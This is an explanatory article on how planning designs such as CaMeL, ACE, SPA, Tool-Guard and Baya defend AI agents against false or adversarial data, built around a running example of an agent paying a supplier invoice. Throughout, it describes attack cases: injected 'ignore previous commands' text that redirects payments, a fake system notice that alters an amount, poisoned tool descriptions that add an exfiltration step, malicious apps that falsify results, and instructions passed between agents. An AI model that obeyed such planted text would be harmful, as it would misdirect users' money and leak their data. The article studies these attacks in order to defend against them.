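# Validating AI agent plans against unreliable or adversarial external information sources

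## What a plan takes for granted, and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and acting on what they return. A tool is any program the model can run, such as a web search, a mailbox reader, a database query or a bank's payment function. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions, sometimes with little or no human oversight. Agents that book, buy, pay or install act on information they did not produce. If an agent misreads an invoice, it can make a wrong payment, whereas a chatbot would only misinform its user.

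An agent runs in a loop, which *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines formally. The model starts from a context containing the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and a record of everything done so far. It then chooses either to call a tool with particular arguments or to stop. Outside software executes the call, which may change the world (money moves, a file disappears), and appends the result, called the tool return, to the context. The model then chooses again. Tool returns typically enter the context with no explicit mark of how far to trust them, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out. A paragraph from a stranger's web page ends up beside the user's own words, and the model has to tell them apart.

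A plan is the steps an agent intends to take, with the order, conditions and inputs of each. Some agents never hold more than one step at a time. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compare two extremes. In step-by-step planning the model chooses each action from the query $q$ and the whole history so far,

$$a_t \sim \pi(q, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

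where $\pi$ is the model's way of choosing and each $o$ is a tool return. In full planning it writes the entire sequence from the query alone, $(a_1, \dots, a_T) \sim \pi(q)$, and reconsiders only if something breaks. On questions over knowledge bases and Wikipedia the two were about equally accurate, and full planning used two to three times fewer tokens. These were well-defined lookup tasks, and step-by-step planning may still do better in exploratory work. The choice also matters for security, because in the step-by-step loop outside text reaches the model just as it decides what to do next.

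In that experiment, the full planner went back to its plan when a step failed. In the knowledge-base tasks, a call failed if it returned no valid result. A wrong bank account number would count as a valid result, so the step would not fail and the plan would continue.

### Paying Acme's invoice

Take a request that an office worker might type: "pay Acme's October invoice if it matches the purchase order". The invoice is the supplier's bill, and the purchase order is the buyer's own record of what it agreed to buy and at what price. A sensible plan has five steps:

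1. Fetch the October invoice from the mailbox.
2. Extract the amount due and the bank account to pay.
3. Fetch the purchase order from the company's records.
4. Compare the two.
5. If they match, pay the amount to the account.

The user's request gives a supplier's name, a month and a condition, but no amount, account number or order number. Such gaps are normal in tool use because, as *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) observes, the values that tools return are unknown until a call returns. The plan therefore has blanks that sources fill in. A source is anything outside the agent that supplies information, such as a web page, a document, a database or another agent. Here, the invoice supplies both the amount and the account number. It may also supply the order number, if the agent uses the number printed on the invoice to find the purchase order. In that case, whoever wrote the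 invoice also chose the order it is compared with.

The plan assumes at least four things: Acme issued the invoice, the account belongs to Acme, the order is still open, and the bill is unpaid.

Step 4 only partly checks these assumptions. A match is some evidence that the invoice is genuine, since a forger would have to know the order's details. It is no evidence that the account belongs to the supplier, because a purchase order normally lists goods and prices but not the supplier's bank details. A match also doesn't show whether the invoice has already been paid, since a paid invoice still matches its order.

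### Three meanings of "valid"

Calling this plan valid could mean any of three things, and it is easy to mistake a good result on one for a good result on all three.

Even if a plan's assumptions hold, it can fail as a program. The payment tool might take amounts in cents when the plan gives euros, or the order lookup might accept only an internal number when the plan gives a supplier's name. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built an agent that writes a Python program for a web task and tests it on mocked data before running it on the live site. They report that one test shop's documentation lists product options as optional, but adding shoes to the cart fails unless the call specifies a size and colour. Tests on made-up invoices could likewise show that the Acme plan runs to the end and that it stops when the amounts differ,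 but they could show nothing about the invoice Acme actually sent.

A plan assumes that the rules permit each step, given where the step's inputs came from. A company might let an agent pay any account in its supplier register but forbid it to pay an account number that arrived by email. Because this rule depends on the number's source and not on whether it is correct, it blocks payment to the account in an honest invoice emailed by Acme but allows payment to a wrong number in the register. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) enforces such rules with integrity labels, which record how far to trust each value's origin, and rejects a plan in which a low-trust value would drive an action that requires higher trust.

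Inspecting a plan cannot show whether its assumptions are true. Someone has to check with a bank or in a ledger, for example, that an account is Acme's today. Researchers who fix the plan in advance often set this question aside. Chow and colleagues put misinformation and false information outside their scope. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) excludes "ordinary false or misleading content" that would fool a human as well. In its example of a shopper who wants the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200, the paper addresses a review on a $2,000 pair that instructs the model to ignore the budget, but not extra positive reviews for the second-best pair in the price range. That is a reasonable boundary for a security paper, but a user trying to pay Acme loses the same money whether an injected instruction or a false account number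 misdirects the payment.

### Error, staleness, manipulation

Suppose the account number on the invoice differs by two digits from the one in the company's supplier register. Someone at Acme may have mistyped the number, Acme may have changed banks since the company last updated the register, or a thief may have edited the invoice. The mismatch looks the same in all three cases, but confirming each one would take a different check.

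Because an honest error is accidental, a record that someone else made independently is unlikely to repeat it. If a clerk at Acme makes a mistake on an invoice, comparing the invoice with such a record will probably expose it. Rereading the invoice is a poor check for the clerk's mistake, although it may reveal that the agent misread a digit in step 2.

Comparing sources can mislead when a value is stale. If three systems copied Acme's old account number from the same form last year, they will agree and all be wrong, even though the number was once correct and the source is honest. It helps to know when someone last confirmed the value, and to ask whoever holds the current one as close to the time of payment as possible. Many companies do not do this. BetaNews' *Finance teams know AI-powered fraud is growing* reports a survey of 250 senior finance executives at US enterprises, in which only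 32 percent of companies validated suppliers' bank details continuously or in real time, and 13 percent had no process for validating them. The survey comes from Trustpair, a vendor with an interest in the result, but even allowing for that, a company's own register is a doubtful standard to check account details against.

Manipulation is harder to detect than an honest error because a forger can anticipate the check. Someone who knows that the agent compares invoices with orders will copy the order's number, items and total onto the forged invoice. ITWeb's *Beyond the red flags* describes such an invoice, sent from a compromised email account with the correct order reference, familiar line items and a plausible amount. A recent date proves little because the forger chooses it. Agreement between two sources helps only if the forger could not write to both.

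So the check has to use a channel that the forger does not control, preferably one the company chose before the invoice arrived, such as a phone number already on file. *Business Email Compromise* (2024), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), similarly advises human staff to verify requests for changes in account information through secondary channels or two-factor authentication. Replying to the email that carried the invoice would not be a reliable check, because criminals frequently run the scam from genuine accounts they have taken over.

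### Changing the steps and changing the values

Manipulation can target an agent's control flow or its data flow, two terms from software security. Control flow is which steps the agent carries out and in what order, and data flow is which values pass from one step to another. In the Acme plan, "pay only if they match" is part of the control flow, and the account number passed from step 2 to step 5 is part of the data flow.

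Attackers usually target control flow through indirect prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in content that an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. The attack is indirect because the attacker never talks to the agent. An honest user sends the agent to a page or file that already contains the instructions. In a banking example from *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), the user asks the agent to verify a refund and transfer that exact amount to savings. The agent reads planted text telling it to ignore its previous commands, and it pays a bill instead.

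In the step-by-step loop, such text stays in the context and the model rereads it at every later decision. Wen and colleagues measured the effect on an undefended agent using AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in the tool returns of simulated tasks. In tasks of four rounds, the attack succeeded 60.53 percent of the time when the text arrived in the first round, 15.38 percent in the second, 5.88 percent in the third, and never in the fourth. The rates fell in a different pattern in tasks of three rounds (40.26 percent, then 35.00, then zero), so the exact shape of the decline may not mean much. But attacks clearly succeed more often when the text arrives early, and in the Acme plan the invoice is the first thing the agent reads.

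An attack on data flow changes the values a plan uses without changing its steps. In a companion example from *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a user asks the agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A planted "correction" falsifies the total, so the agent uses the right tool and pays the right person but sends the wrong amount. In a case from *VIGIL* (2026) that is closer to Acme's, the user asks the agent to pay the exact amount in an invoice file. The file reader returns a fake system notice with an instruction to pay a different amount, and the agent pays 9999. Taking tools away from the agent does not stop an attack that needs only the tools the task already uses, as *AttriGuard* (2026) explains, and an agent that pays invoices needs a payment tool.

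Writers use "data flow" for two sorts of attack. The fake notice in the *VIGIL* case is an instruction that tells the agent to swap one number for another. Wen and colleagues define data-flow manipulation similarly, as injected text that alters the arguments of a tool call. Girrens and Wang use the idea more widely and stress that an attack on data flow needs no explicit malicious instruction. A filter that looks for instructions in tool returns might catch the fake notice, but it would miss a plain false number because there is no instruction to detect.

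Girrens and Wang also use an Acme invoice, one that carries both an attacker's account number and a malicious instruction. Without the instruction, it would be an ordinary invoice with the right order number and total, except that a thief has changed the account number. The agent fetches the invoice and correctly extracts the amount and the account number. It then fetches the purchase order, finds that the two match, and pays. The agent takes every step the user wanted, in the order the user wanted, and the invoice contains no instructions for it to follow, yet the money goes to the thief.

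Checking the agent's actions against the user's request does not help much either. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) derives a reference set of permitted actions from only the user's instruction and the tool definitions, which keeps planted text out of the set. But the Acme request contains no account number, so the reference set has no correct number to check the payment against. PlanGuard targets injected instructions rather than altered data such as a changed digit.

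False values in invoices are also an old problem. In *How AI is changing the fight against invoice fraud*, Kim, finance chief of the vendor Ottimate, lists a slightly altered bank account number among the subtle anomalies found in otherwise legitimate-looking transactions. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted 305,033 incidents of business email compromise worldwide between October 2013 and December 2023, with exposed losses of about $55.5 billion, and puts the losses for 2025 at $3 billion. Those figures cover every variety of the scam, not only altered invoices, and most of the people deceived were presumably clerks. An agent that takes over a clerk's job is exposed to the same false values, and also to hidden instructions that would not have affected the clerk.

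The table lists each assumption of the Acme plan and the ways that assumption can fail. None of the manipulations in the last column requires an instruction to the agent.

| Assumption | Honest error | Staleness | Deliberate manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice is genuine | Acme billed the wrong customer | Acme has since withdrawn it and issued a corrected one | A thief forged it and sent it from a hijacked mailbox |
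| The account is Acme's | Someone mistyped a digit, or the agent misread one | Acme changed banks after the last update of the register | A thief replaced the account number on a real invoice |
| The order is open | A clerk entered the wrong status | The buyer cancelled the order after the agent fetched it | An insider reopened an old order to fit a false invoice |
| The bill is unpaid | A bookkeeper recorded the payment against another invoice | A colleague paid it this morning and the ledger updates overnight | A fraudster resubmitted a paid bill under a new invoice number |

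## Writing the plan before reading untrusted content

If an agent writes its full plan before it acts, a hidden instruction in Acme's invoice cannot add a step, because the agent reads the invoice only after the plan is complete. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) calls this design plan-then-execute. A planner, usually a strong language model, turns the request into a structured plan, and an executor carries it out one step at a time.

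How much protection this gives depends on the executor. Del Rosario and colleagues allow anything from a simple loop over function calls to a full step-by-step agent that handles one item of the plan. If the executor is an agent, a model is again reading outside text just before it acts. Piet and colleagues raise this objection to web agents that write a high-level plan and then let a model work out each step from the live page. Giving the executor only the tools for the current step limits the damage. An executor with only a calculator cannot send an email while adding up a bill, whatever the bill contains. But the step that pays Acme needs the payment tool, so this restriction cannot rule out misuse of that tool during that step.

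Even a strict executor will pass bad data from one step to the next. In an example from Del Rosario and colleagues, an agent plans to find a company report on the web and email a summary to the chief executive. Whoever controls the website cannot add a third step, but can get a phishing message into the email.

The planner may also read untrusted content, because most planners see a description of every available tool and third parties write many of those descriptions.

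### Poisoned descriptions and the attacks on IsolateGPT

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) designed ACE after finding ways to break an earlier system, IsolateGPT. Both let a language model use third-party apps. An app here is a tool with a plain-language description, a schema for its inputs and outputs, and the code that implements it.

IsolateGPT runs each app in its own isolated environment, and a central hub passes information between them. A planner in the hub reads the user's request and the app descriptions and writes a detailed plan, but IsolateGPT keeps only the plan's list of apps. Another model in the hub, the execution manager, picks an app from the list, reads what it returns, and picks again. The apps cannot access each other directly, but all their outputs enter the execution manager's context and can influence its next choice, as in the step-by-step loop.

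The attacks all use the same small scenario. A user wants the fare between two streets and has two fare apps installed, one of them malicious.

- The malicious app's description contains an instruction to leave the competitor out of any fare plan. The planner complies, and the user sees one fare without learning that the other app was available.
- The malicious app returns instructions to report a normal fare for itself and an inflated one for the competitor. The competitor's app worked correctly, but the user sees a wrong number under its name.
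- The malicious app returns a claim that all fare apps are compromised and used for illegal activities. The execution manager stops before it runs the other app and reports a technical problem.

A poisoned tool description can do harm even if the plan never uses that tool. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, give the example of a user who wants to move $5,000 between two accounts. The description of an unrelated backup tool includes an instruction to email the account information to a certain address before any transfer. The planner adds the email step but never calls the backup tool. The researchers tested such attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o as the planner. They poisoned about 40 percent of the tools in each group, choosing those that agents seldom use. Five existing defences, including a filter that removes tools irrelevant to the task, reduced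 the attack's success rate but left it relatively high.

Their own defence, Tool-Guard, keeps the tool descriptions but limits which ones the planner sees together. Before each call, it checks that the call fits the user's request and that the arguments come from the request or from an earlier tool return. When a call fails, Tool-Guard moves the tool to a separate list. It then queries the planner once with each list, so that a description on one list cannot influence how the planner uses a tool on the other. Shi and colleagues report that this reduced attack success to a negligible level and used about 50% more tokens. The argument check would not help with an altered invoice, though, because the thief's account number does come from an earlier tool return.

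### ACE, phase by phase

ACE (short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute) keeps tool descriptions away from the planner altogether. The planner doesn't even know which apps the user has installed.

It starts with a model that sees only the user's request and writes specifications for abstract tools. Each tool has a name, a description, and typed inputs and outputs, but no code. For a request to summarise a document, the model might invent one tool that loads a document and another that summarises text. Li and colleagues steer the model towards the broad groups that real apps fall into, such as file access, text processing and data retrieval, so they expect the invented tools to resemble real apps.

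The planner then writes a program over the abstract tools, in a cut-down version of Python. The program may contain if-statements, loops over a range of whole numbers, and while-loops that test a single variable. It may not break out of a loop early, and it can use only part of Python's standard library. These limits make it easier for other software to analyse every path through the program before it runs. For the Acme request, the abstract plan might look like this, with amounts in cents:

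```
def main():
    invoice: str = InvoiceFinder(supplier="Acme", month="October")
    amount: int = AmountExtractor(document=invoice)
    account: str = AccountExtractor(document=invoice)
    ordered: int = OrderTotalFinder(supplier="Acme", month="October")
    if amount == ordered:
        PaymentSender(account=account, amount=amount)
        display("Paid Acme's October invoice.")
    else:
        display("The invoice and the order differ. No payment sent.")
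```

A fuller version would compare items and quantities as well as totals. The user provides the supplier's name and the month, and the program gets every other value while it runs. Nothing in the invoice can add a second payment or delete the comparison, but the invoice's writer still influences which branch runs and decides where the money goes.

Next, ACE turns the abstract plan into a concrete one by finding an installed app for each abstract tool. It first discards apps whose descriptions score too low on a measure of text similarity to the abstract tool's description. A model then takes one abstract tool and one installed app at a time and decides, yes or no, whether the app can do the job. If their formats differ, for instance in the order of their arguments, the model also writes a small translation layer.

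ACE judges each app in a separate decision, which counters the attack that excluded a competitor. An instruction to leave out another fare app has no effect, because that text doesn't appear when ACE judges the other app. An app can presumably still exaggerate its own abilities and get a yes it doesn't deserve.

Several apps may match, which leaves a choice among concrete plans. ACE collects the privileges that all the apps in a plan require, such as access to the network or to files, into one set $R$. It prefers plan $Y$ to plan $X$ only if

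$$R(Y) \subsetneq R(X),$$

that is, if $Y$ needs some of the same privileges as $X$ and no others. A plan that needs the network and files beats one that needs the network, files and system access. A plan that needs only the network and a plan that needs only files are not comparable, and ACE breaks ties at random. The rule limits what a bad app can do to the user's computer. It is little use against dishonesty, since an app needs no special privileges to return a false fare.

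Before anything runs, ACE also checks that private data will not flow to apps that aren't cleared to receive it. The next section covers this kind of check.

During execution, the program and each app run in separate containers, and every message between them passes through a trusted process called the orchestrator. When the program reaches `PaymentSender`, the orchestrator checks the format of the inputs, starts the app with only the privileges it needs, and checks that the return value has the declared type. The value then goes into a variable. ACE's own models never read it, so any instructions in it, such as to stop or to inflate a rival's fare, can't influence them.

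### What ACE's 100 percent counts

Li and colleagues tested ACE on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which a user's app returns text with a hidden instruction to call one of the attacker's apps. Some of those calls would harm the user directly, and the rest would leak data. ACE never called an attacker's app with any of the models they used, which they report as 100 percent security.

In this experiment, a case counts as a success if no attacker app ran, even if the user's task failed, so an agent that refused every request would also score 100 percent. The score follows almost directly from the design, because the program contains no call to the attacker's app and no model reads the attacker's instruction to call it. The experiment is useful for checking that the implementation works as designed.

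The utility figures better show how much this approach reduces usefulness. The best pair of models used GPT-4o for the abstract plan and o3-mini for the matching. With that pair, ACE matched the right app in 82.1 percent of cases, and the right app then ran without error 91.7 percent of the time, which gives 75.2 percent overall. With GPT-4o in both roles, ACE matched the right app in only 55.3 percent of cases, and the overall figure was 47.2 percent. Since the abstract planner was the same both times, most of the improvement probably came from better matching. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so a current pair might well do better. "Utility" here means that the right app ran and returned a valid output, so a fare app that returned a well-formed but wrong fare would pass.

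So an app can still return false data. ACE stops a malicious fare app from changing the competitor's fare, but not from misreporting its own. If the user installed a malicious `AccountExtractor`, it could return the thief's account number when given a legitimate invoice. The orchestrator would pass the number along because it is a string, as declared.

### CaMeL: one model plans, another reads

ACE can work on a document's text only through an installed app. Invoices come in many layouts, so a language model is the obvious tool for finding the amount due. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which uses two models so that one can read untrusted text safely.

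*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how to split the work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a Python program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, calls the quarantined model whenever the program needs something read, and stores the answer in a variable without showing it to the planning model. The interpreter also enforces policies, covered in the next section, on which values may go into which tool calls. In the Acme plan, the quarantined model would extract the amount and the account number. An instruction hidden in the invoice might cause it to return the wrong account number, but could not make it send an email, because it has no tools.

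In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30 percent), while SecureClaw completed 59. The rerun used an adapter to run CaMeL's released code, so some of the gap between 77 and 30 percent may come from the setup. Neither figure is a safe estimate of how much the design reduces task completion.

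The guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The main agent requests information on job applicants from a database agent, has it summarised, and asks a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the main agent both treated the instruction as data, and their programs did not change. But the main agent included the summary in its message to the messaging agent, which treats whatever the main agent sends as its user's request. The messaging agent's planning model read the planted instruction as part of that request and added a step that emailed the data out.

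Suppose Acme's mail agent fetches the invoice, and the main agent sends a payments agent the instruction "pay this invoice" followed by the invoice's text. The thief has then written part of the payments agent's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose sending instructions and untrusted values over separate channels, so that the receiving planner sees only the instructions. In their benchmark tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels, though the agents completed fewer tasks.

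### Computer use and the web

Writing the plan first assumes that each action's effect is predictable before it runs. `PaymentSender(account, amount)` has a fixed meaning, but Piet and colleagues point out that the same click at a given point on the screen might open a product page, submit a purchase or delete an item. Many actions also become visible only after earlier ones have run, so a planner without access to the screen can't determine which actions are available.

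One solution is to have the planner write a single program in advance, with a branch for each screen state it can foresee. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) took this approach when they adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through screenshots and clicks. To pay Acme through a supplier portal, for example, the program might test whether a cookie banner is visible and then whether the login page is showing. At each test, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, another quarantined call compares the description with the prediction and returns true or false, and the interpreter takes the corresponding branch.

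These programs get long. CaMeL plans for AgentDojo tasks averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. Plans for computer-use tasks averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, and about half of each plan went unused on any given run.

On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Foerster and colleagues report that UI-TARS, a small open model, went from 24.4 percent without the defence to 29.0 percent with it. But the 29.0 percent counts a task as solved if any of three attempts worked, and it includes 30 tasks that the benchmark cannot score automatically and marks as successes by default. On the other 339 tasks, the first attempt solved 15.0 percent. They also report that the design retains up to 57 percent of the performance of larger models, but that figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five attempts allowed. The first attempt gives 28.4 percent on the same tasks. First-attempt results are more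 relevant to tasks such as paying an invoice, where a user cannot let the agent try five times and keep the best result.

An attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering can work even when the plan is fixed. The attacker deceives the model that looks at the screen, without changing the program. In their main example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The program already contains a branch for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicks, and the click opens the attacker's website. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code caught the fake banners that the code marked as advertisements but missed another type. Asking a second model to confirm did not reliably help. Foerster and colleagues expect a task-specific plan, such as one for transferring funds, to be harder to steer because the attacker would have to deceive the vision model several times in a coordinated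 way.

The other solution is to replace clicking with ordinary tool calls. Piet and colleagues want websites to offer named operations with typed inputs and documented effects. They labelled 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated shops, forums and similar sites, and judged that a program written in advance could handle every one. For 81 percent of the tasks, the program would need no language model while it ran. The other 19 percent would need a quarantined model to interpret text. They did not run an agent, and they assumed that each site had a complete and trustworthy interface. The sites' actual interfaces fall well short of this. The native interface of WebArena's forum, for example, supports only a third of the forum tasks.

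Chow and colleagues wrote the missing interfaces by hand for their program-writing agent, Baya. Across three models, Baya completed 77.8 percent of 581 WebArena tasks, compared with 66.7 percent for a step-by-step agent with the same interfaces and 55.1 percent for one with only a browser. No attack succeeded against Baya on WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents, while attacks on the two step-by-step agents succeeded 16.2 and 25.5 percent of the time.

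Security restrictions rarely improve performance, and the improvement here was not uniform. Baya did worse than the step-by-step agent with the same interfaces on some combinations of model and site, mostly in the shop environments. Chow and colleagues give the example of reordering an item, which takes a click on "Reorder" in the browser but several separate calls through the shop's interface, from finding the customer's number to entering the shipping details. Baya was also slower, taking 327 seconds per task compared with 87, and cost about twice as much.

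*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports less encouraging results for planning ahead without such interfaces. Its full-plan agent stopped early more often than a step-by-step agent and reached a final answer less often. The paper recommends full plans for highly structured sites and step-by-step planning where pages change or depend on data.

The hand-written interfaces are a limitation, but automating them would bring back the problem of poisoned descriptions. A model that writes an interface by exploring a live shopping site will read the reviews there. Piet and colleagues warn that a planted review could lead it to write a `get_reviews` function that also sends data to an attacker. Every later plan would then treat that function as trusted, even if the planner itself never read the site.

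### When an abstract plan can be filled in

Some requests cannot be planned in advance. Piet and colleagues give the example "read my emails and complete all the action items inside them", where the steps are in the emails. If strangers sent those emails, the agent would be following untrusted instructions, which the design is meant to prevent.

Even when a request does determine its steps, the plan can fail once the agent uses the actual tools. Researchers in classical AI planning studied a similar problem. ABSTRIPS, which Earl Sacerdoti described in 1974, planned for a robot that moved between rooms. It ranked each action's preconditions by how hard they were to bring about and planned first as if only the hardest ones mattered. At that stage it considered whether two rooms shared a door, because the robot could not build one. It could add a step to open the door later in planning.

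This works well if the details never ruin the outline. In the early 1990s, Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang gave that condition a name, the downward refinement property. It holds if, whenever a problem has any concrete solution, every abstract solution can be refined into a concrete one:

$$\exists\, \text{concrete solution} \;\Rightarrow\; \forall P_{\text{abstract}}\ \exists P_{\text{concrete}} \text{ that refines } P_{\text{abstract}}.$$

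With this property, a planner never has to discard an outline and start again. Otherwise, it can pick a reasonable outline that can't be turned into a working plan. For example, if the robot's outline goes through the nearest door, and that door is locked and has no key, adding detail won't fix the plan, even though a longer route is open.

The Acme plan can fail in the same way. It calls `OrderTotalFinder` with a supplier and a month. Suppose the company's order database accepts only an order number, and no installed tool can find that number from the supplier's name. The database is clearly the right app, and the matching model might well match it. But the translation layer can only rearrange the inputs it has, and none of them is an order number, so the abstract plan has no workable concrete version.

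The task is still possible, because Acme printed the order number on the invoice. An abstract plan that extracted the number and used it to fetch the order would run, but it would let the invoice's writer choose the order, which the original plan avoided. An agent that keeps rewriting its plan until something runs will end up with this less safe plan.

ACE is more exposed to this problem than ABSTRIPS was, because ABSTRIPS could insert new steps as it added detail, whereas ACE replaces each abstract tool with exactly one installed app. If no acceptable set of apps exists, ACE stops with an error. The failed matches on InjecAgent more likely occurred because the planner invented a tool that didn't resemble the right app, or because the matching model compared the two incorrectly. Missing tools probably weren't the cause, since Li and colleagues had ported the benchmark's user apps into their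 system.

CaMeL and Baya avoid many of these dead ends by showing the planner which tools exist. A planner given the order database's input format would not have written a search by supplier. But someone has to vet the tool descriptions, and the attacks on IsolateGPT show the danger of leaving them unvetted. Vetting seems manageable for a company with a dozen internal tools, which could also make the original plan work by adding a search by supplier to the order database. For an assistant whose user installs apps from strangers, it is easier to justify hiding the installed apps from the planner, as ACE does, even though some plans then cannot run.

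## Checking the written plan before anything runs

Once an agent has written its plan, other software can examine the plan without running it, much as a compiler examines a program. Some checks test whether the steps could work, and others test whether the plan lets untrusted information drive an action. At this point the agent has not moved any money or received any outside text, so rejecting a plan wastes only the time spent writing it.

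### Whether the steps could work

In classical planning, every action has preconditions, which must be true before it runs, and effects, which are true afterward. For the payment to Acme, the preconditions might be that the agent has an amount and an account number, that the invoice matches the order, and that the bill is unpaid. The effect is that the bill is paid.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use the standard definition of a valid plan. A task has a starting state $s_0$, a set of goal states $G$, and a function $\gamma$ that gives the state resulting from an action. Where an action's preconditions fail, $\gamma$ is undefined. A plan $(a_1, \dots, a_T)$ is valid if

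$$s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t)\ \text{is defined for } t = 1, \dots, T, \quad\text{and}\quad s_T \in G.$$

A validator is a program that works through the plan from $s_0$ and reports the first action whose preconditions do not hold. It needs a formal description of the actions and the starting state, usually in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). It would stop at the payment in a plan that pays Acme before comparing the invoice with the order. The definition covers a single sequence of actions, so the validator has to check the Acme plan twice, once for the case where the totals match and once for the case where they differ.

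Because language models plan unreliably, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo in 2024, a design that relies on such validators. The model proposes a plan, external verifiers check it, and any errors they find go back to the model, which tries again. If the verifiers are sound, they never accept an invalid plan, however poor the model's first attempts were. Asking the model to check its own work is not a good substitute. In earlier experiments that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues summarise, models' critiques of their own plans made the plans worse, while sound external verifiers improved them.

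Their own experiments, published in October 2026, measured how often agents need this help. The 50 tasks included stacking blocks, assigning hospital patients to beds, and moving internet traffic between servers. Each task had a PDDL model, but the language models were given only an English description. In one setting, the language model had to return a whole plan or declare the task unsolvable. In the other, it acted one step at a time through tools and could query the current state, but the attempt ended as soon as it tried an action whose preconditions did not hold.

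The best combination, GPT-4o with a prompt to reason first, wrote valid plans for 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (77.5 percent). No model solved more than 40 percent when acting one step at a time, even though an agent in that setting could have written a whole plan and then carried it out. A validator would catch most of the failures. Depending on the prompting strategy, 46 to 64 percent of the whole plans for solvable tasks contained an action whose preconditions did not hold, and these plans made up 89 percent of the failures. Giving the step-by-step agents a critic, which was another call to the same model, made almost no difference. Unmet preconditions ended 66 percent of attempts at solvable tasks with the critic and 67 percent without it.

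The other ten tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts. An agent that has no tool for finding an order by supplier may therefore write a plan that cannot work instead of reporting the problem. A validator would reject that plan, but the agent might keep proposing new ones, because the rejection would not show that every other plan must fail too.

These rates are probably too pessimistic for current agents. The researchers deliberately chose models without built-in long reasoning, all from early 2025 or earlier, and ran each configuration once.

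In this study the formal model could not be wrong, because it defined the task. An accounts department would have to write its own formal model, and a language model may not help much. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, review 38 studies and report that, on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations from English into PDDL had the right meaning. They rate the certainty of most of their main findings as very low, so the range may not hold elsewhere. But a translation can be well-formed PDDL and still have the wrong meaning, and the validator will then check the plan against the wrong problem.

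If the model of the payment step omits the precondition that the account belongs to Acme, the validator will accept a plan that pays a thief. Adding the precondition does not help if the starting state already lists the invoice's account as Acme's. A better model would make a lookup the only action that can establish ownership, so that no plan could pass validation without one. The validator could then guarantee that the agent looks up the owner, but not that the result is correct.

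### Following each value from its source

A precondition such as "the agent has an account number" holds whether the number came from the supplier register or from a stranger's email. Information-flow control distinguishes the two sources by attaching a label to every value, combining labels when values combine, and comparing the resulting label with what each action requires. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the most common labels, which are trusted or untrusted for integrity and public or secret for confidentiality.

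Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, applies this method to a complete plan before the first step runs. Its planner writes the plan in a small language that can call tools, query a quarantined model, branch and loop. The language has no arithmetic or text templates, so the checker can determine exactly which values each step depends on.

A label in SPA is a pair $(c, i)$, where $c$ is the confidentiality class and $i$ the integrity class. When a value depends on two others, labelled $(c, i)$ and $(d, j)$, SPA combines their labels by the rule

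$$(c, i) \sqcup (d, j) = (c \sqcup d,\ \ i \sqcap j).$$

The result of combining two values is at least as secret as each of them and no more trusted than either. For example, the sum of a trusted number and an untrusted one is untrusted. The same rule applies to the quarantined model's answers, so its summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted.

Before admitting a call to a tool $f$, SPA combines the labels of all the arguments $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with a label called $pc$ (for "program counter"), which records what the plan depended on to reach this step:

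$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = pc \sqcup \lambda(x_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \lambda(x_n).$$

Each tool has a highest confidentiality class that it may receive, $C_{\text{in}}(f)$, and a lowest integrity class that it will accept, $I_{\text{in}}(f)$. SPA admits the call only if

$$C(\lambda_{\text{eff}}) \sqsubseteq_C C_{\text{in}}(f) \quad\text{and}\quad I_{\text{in}}(f) \sqsubseteq_I I(\lambda_{\text{eff}}).$$

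The data must not be too secret for the tool, and it must be trusted enough. The tool's output then gets the label $\lambda_{\text{eff}} \sqcup \lambda_{\text{out}}(f)$, where $\lambda_{\text{out}}(f)$ is a baseline label for what the tool reads. A mailbox reader needs this baseline because its output is untrusted even if the user chose every argument.

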